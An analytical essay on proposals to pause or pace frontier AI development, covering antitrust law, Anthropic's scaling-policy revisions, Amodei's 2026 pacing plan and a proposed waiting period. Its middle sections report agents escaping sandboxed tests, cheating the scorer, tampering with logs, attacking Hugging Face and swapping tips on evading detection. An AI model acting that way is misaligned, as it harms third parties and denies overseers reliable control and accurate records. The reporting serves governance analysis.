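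Under the coordinated scheme, the company that made the discovery is supposed to stop until it has analysed the model and added safeguards. In the voluntary version, its competitors can carry on, though they may come under pressure to stop. With a contract or a shared auditor, every participant stops work on similar models, even if its own models have passed their tests. Companies that never joined can continue. A law can cover companies that would have refused to join, but not those in other countries.

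Anthropic's policy could thus commit it to the worst outcome in the two-developer game, in which it slows down while the other developer races. The coordinated scheme avoids that outcome among its members, but it is much more intrusive, because a company can lose months of work over a fault in another company's model.

Anthropic has come close to the first of these situations. Its models approached the ASL-3 threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the models had crossed the threshold. The policy led to stronger safeguards but not to a pause. If the participating companies had shared an auditor, a failed test could have halted similar work at all of them.

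### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal in themselves, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause looks very much like one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

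Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, safety might not count as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might treat AI differently, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom a lenient federal government can't restrain.

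The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Voluntary pausing is fairly safe, because companies that decide separately haven't agreed to anything. A contract between competitors carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. The notification duties, verification and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett note that European law creates a similar problem, because it bans anticompetitive agreements between companies.

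A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal order to stop aren't conspiring. Without one, companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department for an opinion on a planned collaboration, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that this often takes months. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on business collaborations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American think tank, urged them to create explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

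Officials have offered limited encouragement. MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reports that Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, rejected an exemption on national security grounds. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that Assefi, who held the post by April 2026, was open to "creative solutions" but still intended to crack down on unlawful collaborations.

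American law already exempts some sharing of cybersecurity information, and an earlier article in Lawfare suggested using that exemption as a model for AI safety. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (July 2026), takes a similar approach. It would let companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce AI security risks, which include sabotage through malicious code or manipulated data and attempts to copy a model's capabilities. An agreement to stop training because a model is too capable doesn't clearly serve that purpose, so the bill might not protect companies that jointly pause.

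### Preparing for a pause, or replacing one

Anthropic's policy avoided the antitrust problem because it involved no agreement with competitors. In 2023, people who worried about AI disagreed over whether such policies would make a wider pause more likely or become an excuse not to have one.

Holden Karnofsky, who was promoting responsible scaling policies at the time and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately. His ideal pause would cover chip production and work on better algorithms as well as large training runs. He feared that campaigning for it would produce something much weaker, such as a ban in a few countries or a ban only on large training runs. Methods and hardware would keep improving during such a ban, and progress could be extraordinarily fast once it ended.

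Karnofsky saw conditional policies as a compromise that people with very different expectations could support. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can agree to stop if it appears, because they don't expect to have to. Once people accept that some evidence would justify a pause, they can argue about which evidence. He also thought regulation was necessary and should be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

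Paul Christiano, whose ideas Anthropic had drawn on, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the policies made a pause more likely if companies couldn't build protections quickly enough. He too said they were no substitute for regulation. *RSPs are pauses done right* supported the policies more strongly, arguing that governments could adopt a concrete policy but didn't know how to respond to vague calls for a pause.

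Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave Anthropic credit for its security promises and for planning its finances around a pause. But he thought the promise to stop training was weak, because it applied only while Anthropic lacked the required security, which the company could install whenever it chose. Once that security was in place, no test result would require Anthropic to stop training. The policy also left almost all of the details of ASL-4 for later, though he thought training itself might become dangerous at that level.

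His larger worry was that governments might settle for too little if companies presented these policies as the sensible middle ground and treated supporters of a pause as extremists. He said he would have applauded the same policy if Anthropic had called it a stopgap and campaigned for stronger action. He therefore welcomed Amodei's remark at Bletchley that the policies were a prototype for regulation.

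Events since then partly support both sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 companies that followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which supports Karnofsky's view that voluntary policies could lead to regulation. But requiring companies to publish a plan is far weaker than requiring them to stop, and Mowshowitz feared this kind of outcome.

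### Anthropic drops the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and abandoned its promise to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before longer studies finished. Such evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The strongest security standard, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

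Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic refused to judge its models by comparison with its competitors'. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models didn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that ignoring them would help avoid a race to the bottom. The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to include any developer about to cross a threshold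 without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 change turned this exception into the normal rule, but given the earlier versions it was less sudden than it looked.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised regular public reports on risk. It will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in two situations:

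- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then wait until it matches them.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was not clear evidence that no other developer was close. The other condition fails if even one competitor is careless or secretive. Better-than-even odds were enough in the two-developer assurance game, but Anthropic requires something much closer to certainty about all its rivals at once. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

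Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that Anthropic's own staff had created that impression. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many statements in 2023 and 2024 had sounded more ironclad than they should have, and called this poor judgement.

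Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once promised to. Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. This matters for pacing because the main penalty for breaking the 2023 promise was damage to Anthropic's reputation, and Anthropic judged that damage acceptable before any test had forced it to stop.

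Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be open about its intentions than to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it on paper and use the exception. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the risks. They also concluded that if no company can stop alone without falling behind, as Anthropic argued, then Anthropic should have been pressing harder for rules that bind everyone.

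By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for the option to slow down or temporarily pause. In an essay on recursive self-improvement that Felstead discusses, it said it expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would handle all three, provided that competitors could lawfully hire one.

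## The three-step plan of September 2026

Amodei's plan grew out of two earlier requests. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have a way to slow AI down, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build one. Neither Anthropic nor the employees asked anyone to slow down at that point, but Amodei did on 12 September.

### Asking for a brake

The June request came from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company. They had collected figures on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

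In a more telling test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In that test, people set the goal. Claude was weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Human judgement therefore still limited the speed of the work. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and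 people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times faster.

Favaro and Clark wanted the option to slow down or pause so that society and alignment research could keep up with the technology. They promised research on how developers could check that others had slowed down. They expected checking to be harder than in earlier arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause immediately, they wrote, but that would mostly change who was in the lead.

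The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked other companies. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier, according to passages quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

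Amodei signed the letter, along with Clark, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) reported that both companies endorsed it. The signers made a modest request for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further. He thought the letter was mainly valuable as evidence that many people inside the companies expected automated research to speed up soon and were terrified of the consequences.

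A company could endorse the letter without changing what it was doing. Altman was in a similar position that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down now

Amodei gave two reasons for moving from preparation to action. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that this could happen faster than people could learn to understand and control the resulting systems. The June figures support the claim that research was speeding up. The length of the software tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven months. The figures also suggest that AI was still some way from building its successors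 without people.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, with each agent in its own sealed computing environment, but the agents got out and reached the internet. OpenAI later invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

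Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked.

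Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The attack caused little economic damage, but he thought more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

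METR found that the agents were after information about a test, which is far from trying to seize the internet. But even this trivial aim led hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, and more capable agents with an equally trivial aim could do much more damage. Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is much less certain than the account of the attack. He offered it as a worry, and one incident is little evidence of how quickly a swarm's abilities would grow.

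Amodei had other incidents to worry about. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. In the week before the essay, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

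Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, found the timing suspicious and saw "existential risk" as marketing for Anthropic. The resignation may well have affected when Amodei published. But it can't explain his whole position, because in June Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down, and in July Amodei had signed the employees' letter.

### What each step requires

The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Nolan reported that the evaluators would see whatever Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see and could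 publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and the right to publish is valuable. But in September the evaluators had no such commitment to check, because Anthropic hadn't promised to keep to any particular pace. Their job was to verify, report and advise. They could tell the public that a training run was reckless, but the plan gave them no power to stop it. Anthropic had also entered the arrangement voluntarily and was free to end it.

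Under the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some forms of agreement would need government support because of legal problems, chiefly antitrust. He did not specify a rate, and "unchecked" could imply very different rules. It could mean progress without adequate safety testing, in which case a company could go as fast as it liked if it tested enough, much as under the regime Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. If it means progress above a certain speed, the companies would have to agree on how to measure speed and where to set the limit.

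By November, Amodei described this step as one that governments and industry would take together. That is an improvement, because a government can bind a company that doesn't want to join.

The last step is for the United States and other democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei said they should attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. According to Nolan, Amodei would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be worth having, but it would restrict how people use AI without slowing its progress. In November Amodei named China as the partner and added that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiated.

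Amodei didn't insist that the steps be taken in order, and he expected some to be much harder than others. The easiest step was also the only one anyone had promised to take. Anthropic's June post set a much higher standard for a meaningful slowdown. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that verification inside the companies that accept them. An agreement limited to democracies would not meet the June standard if a developer elsewhere was near the frontier.

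### What an extra year or two would buy

The plan's value depends on Amodei's claim that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Researchers can now observe agents cheating, colluding and hiding evidence, which in 2023 they could mostly only speculate about. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, three people took six days to reconstruct much of what 1,200 agents had done and why.

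Current models can also do some of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Favaro and Clark cautioned that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. If agents can do this for harder problems, a year of safety research in 2027 could accomplish as much as several earlier years.

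But gaining that year would take a sharp slowdown. If critical capabilities are T years away at full speed, developers who want to gain g years have to advance at T / (T + g) of full speed.

| Time left at full speed | Speed needed to gain one year | Speed needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | one third | one fifth |
| 1 year | one half | one third |
| 2 years | two thirds | one half |

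If the critical level is the internet-wide botnet that Amodei thought possible in six to twelve months, developers would have to cut their speed by at least half to gain one year. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance that progress "will still seem fast", unless he had a later danger in mind. Even freezing training compute would gain only ten months if the danger was a year away, and five if it was six months away, because about 55% of the progress would continue by Ho and colleagues' estimates. AI that speeds up the search for better methods would reduce those gains.

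The other limit is the American lead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy could give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. The commercial part is plausible, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. But the lead over China would shrink if Chinese companies didn't slow down too. China's Moonshot was about four and a half months behind Anthropic in the summer of 2026. If American companies halved their speed and Moonshot kept to the trend, it would catch up in about nine months. By then the Americans would have delayed their progress by about four and a half months, the same length as their original lead. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead later and a harsher one sooner, but the total delay would be the same.

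Unreleased American models may make the real lead longer, and Moonshot might slow down if it had less to learn from the leaders, but neither is likely to stretch the lead from four and a half months to two years. The United States would have to slow Chinese developers with export controls or persuade China to slow down as well to gain that much time without losing the lead. The claim about an extra year or two therefore relies heavily on the step that Amodei hedged most.

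Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, doubts that two years would be enough anyway. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI to help them. Because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal.

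Part of this disagreement is about the goal. In September Amodei claimed only that extra time could "greatly reduce" the risk, but in November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would greatly reduce it, yet few people would call 5% very small. The September claim is fairly easy to believe, but the November one holds only if alignment is mostly a matter of careful work with methods that developers have or can soon find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

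Another question is when to use the time. Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 because he thought stronger models would teach researchers more. The same reasoning suggests waiting again, because the models of 2027 should be more instructive than those of 2026. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar fallback plan for a world without a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together just before superintelligence and spend their whole lead on alignment research with the strongest models available. He calls the plan dangerous. It requires the companies to recognise the last safe moment, and agents that can break out of a test may not leave much time to do so. Starting earlier wastes some of the lead on less informative models, but it leaves more room for misjudging how close the danger is.

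### Who should set the pace

The heads of the other leading companies supported Amodei within hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Musk posted "Dario is right", and Trent wrote that Hassabis agreed too. Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Reece (2026) quotes him in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman told his staff that the company was considering slowing development, and it had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards.

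That was a big change from 2023, when only Musk among the four had signed the letter calling for a pause. But only Altman's promise to match the evaluators was specific enough to check. None of the four said how much their company would slow down.

Dave Karpf's main objection is that the companies shouldn't be the ones deciding. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires bank supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because they risk heavy fines. Without that requirement and the threat of fines, he expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in a fraud scandal.

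He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic, they depend on the company's backers. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing similar work beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs there. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment, according to noze, which avoids the first problem in that case but makes the second worse.

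Karpf is less convincing when he says Amodei thinks the industry should regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and under the September plan governments would make embedded evaluators compulsory. But Karpf is right about the arrangement that existed in September, which depended on Anthropic's word. He also has a point that Anthropic tends to ask for rules it already follows, which would therefore cost its competitors more.

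Karpf proposes liability instead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that if companies had to pay when their products hacked websites, under strictly enforced rules, they would slow down to avoid ruinous fines. This has an advantage over a pacing agreement, because nobody has to measure progress or choose a speed. In the two-developer game, liability lowers the payoff for a developer that races alone. Its weakness is that fines come only after the damage is done. The Hugging Face attack did little economic harm, so a penalty based on the harm would have been small, while a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay. Liability would probably make companies more careful with their agents, but it's a poor substitute for rules about the worst cases, and it would do little about developers abroad.

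In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) share Karpf's distrust and call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

A different answer is to ask the public. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long advocated citizens' assemblies, in which people selected by lottery hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly would be well suited to considering how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress, because that is a question of values on which AI researchers have no special authority. Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but his three steps include no way for the public to decide anything. But an assembly couldn't inspect data centres or punish violators, so a government would still have to turn its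 recommendations into law.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's June post gives the charge some support, because it describes in detail how Claude was helping the company build new models faster.

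In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei insisted that the "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes in managing that tension but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

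On the day Anthropic announced the embedded evaluators, Altman promised to match them, which is good evidence for this theory. But a company gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by slowing down. Competitors copy a practice when it helps them recruit staff or win customers, and a slower pace does neither unless everyone adopts it. In September, Anthropic also hadn't slowed down itself, so its competitors had no slower pace to copy.

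Anthropic could have offered a temporary unilateral pause. Alexander argues against the view that a careful company must stop regardless of what others do, because a company that stops for good can no longer use its lead when it matters most. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that a permanent stop is the weakest form of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a version in which a company stops capabilities research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Anthropic's standing offer is to slow down only after its competitors verifiably have. Irving thinks such conditional promises are harder to get than they look, because they require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

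Anthropic could estimate in advance how far a pause of this kind would set it back. A three-month stop that summer would have left it about ten weeks behind OpenAI. Favaro and Clark thought pausing alone would achieve little beyond letting OpenAI overtake Anthropic. But they wrote in June, before Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all said publicly that they agreed with pacing. A limited pause in September would have tested whether the three men meant it.

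## The speed limit in the legislation outlined in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, Amodei outlined a US law to put his plan into effect. The September plan had asked for limits on the rate of progress but did not specify one. One of the five principles in the second essay would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

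### The five principles

The first three principles concern oversight. A company would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents the model caused. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted voluntarily, would become compulsory.

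The other two, the compulsory wait and pacing the frontier, limit speed. The second would set capability thresholds. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a company couldn't train or deploy a model past a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The thresholds resemble Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, except that the law would also bind the company's American competitors. A threshold holds until safety improves, however long that takes, whereas the 60-day wait ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything about the model. But a company that was very good at safety work could pass one threshold after another, and then only the wait would slow it down.

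Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's internal training and internal use, as well as its commercial release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. In June he had asked only for the power to block deployment. The broader power would prevent a company from using a blocked model to build its successor. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects people to fight over the decisions whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Even so, he would rather have the government make these decisions than trust companies to judge their own products.

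### What starts the wait, and what can go on during it

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. One end consists of chores that Anthropic has given its models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds another, "without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. The wait separates the two ends without anyone having to rule on every use of AI in a company's research.

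The wait would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". During the wait, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

During the waiting period, researchers could still develop the next model with the help of any model whose own waiting period had ended. The rule as Amodei words it also wouldn't stop the company from selling the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, and Parekh reports that it allows safety and security work with the new model. A legal version would presumably do the same.

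A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on speed, because an evaluator who can read a company's logs needs to find out only whether its research teams used a particular model between two dates. Safety research would be harder to judge, because a model that finds flaws in a training method is also helping to train a better successor.

The phrase "significantly greater" needs a defined baseline. If a new model is compared with the company's own previous model, every company has to wait and the leader keeps its lead. If it is compared with the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait, and a competitor three weeks behind, as OpenAI was in the summer of 2026, could easily catch up.

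### Four to six turns a year

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of model and, for now, that it gets nothing done during the wait. With a 60-day wait, each generation takes 180 days, so the company produces new generations at 120/180, or 67%, of its former rate. With a 90-day wait, the rate falls to 120/210, or 57%.

The faster the research, the more the wait slows it:

| Research time per generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
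|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A model couldn't contribute to its successor until its wait was over. Even if research took no time, the loop from model to successor could repeat at most about six times a year with a 60-day wait, and four times with a 90-day wait. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The rule doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast research will become, so it suits a danger whose timing nobody can predict.

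The cap doesn't limit the size of each step. 机器之心 gives the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Steps of 4.5 to 6 points, taken four to six times a year, would add 18 to 36 points a year. The public index had been rising by about 14 points a year. The two scales don't match exactly, but a company could probably stay within the cap and still improve its models faster than the whole field did between 2024 and 2026.

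The rule might also change the size of the improvements companies make. A company that has to wait after every big improvement has a reason to make each one bigger. It could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the waiting period, so that small gains would add up.

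### How much time the wait would buy

In practice, companies would keep working with their older models during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a company would spend a wait of w days on work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so it would lose w(1 − 1/s) days. A 60-day wait would therefore delay the company by 20 days if s is 1.5 and by 40 days if s is 3. The delay would be close to the full length of the wait only if each model were far better at research than the one before.

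Lifland simulated a wait of 60 to 90 days that started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. The wait delayed AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait by only 37, because research carries on with a model that is only slightly behind. Both simulations used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also describes his figures as highly uncertain.

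If these estimates are about right, the 60-day wait would gain roughly a third of the year that Amodei gave as the low end of what he hoped for. At the same ratio, gaining the full year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting fell from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's starting length.

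In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would reach the dangerous level, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. By the same count, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei wants. But that is an upper limit, because it assumes that the company makes no progress during each wait. Whether the speed limit delays progress by four months or more than a year depends largely on how much the older models can do.

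The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, the share for capabilities research starts at 64%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year, though they doubt that a year would be enough. The cap would gain more time than the wait and would slow research done with old models as well as new ones. It would also cost the companies far more, and it depends on the disputed boundary between capabilities research and other work.

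A US law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that it would slow Chinese companies somewhat anyway, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Unless it slowed them a lot, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would still use up most or all of the lead that American companies had over Moonshot in the summer of 2026.

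### Choosing what to measure

Someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" better and when it has reached a threshold. Existing laws rely on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less.

Kaplan thinks this will get worse. According to 机器之心, he expects a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it, but the size of a single run no longer shows how capable the model is.

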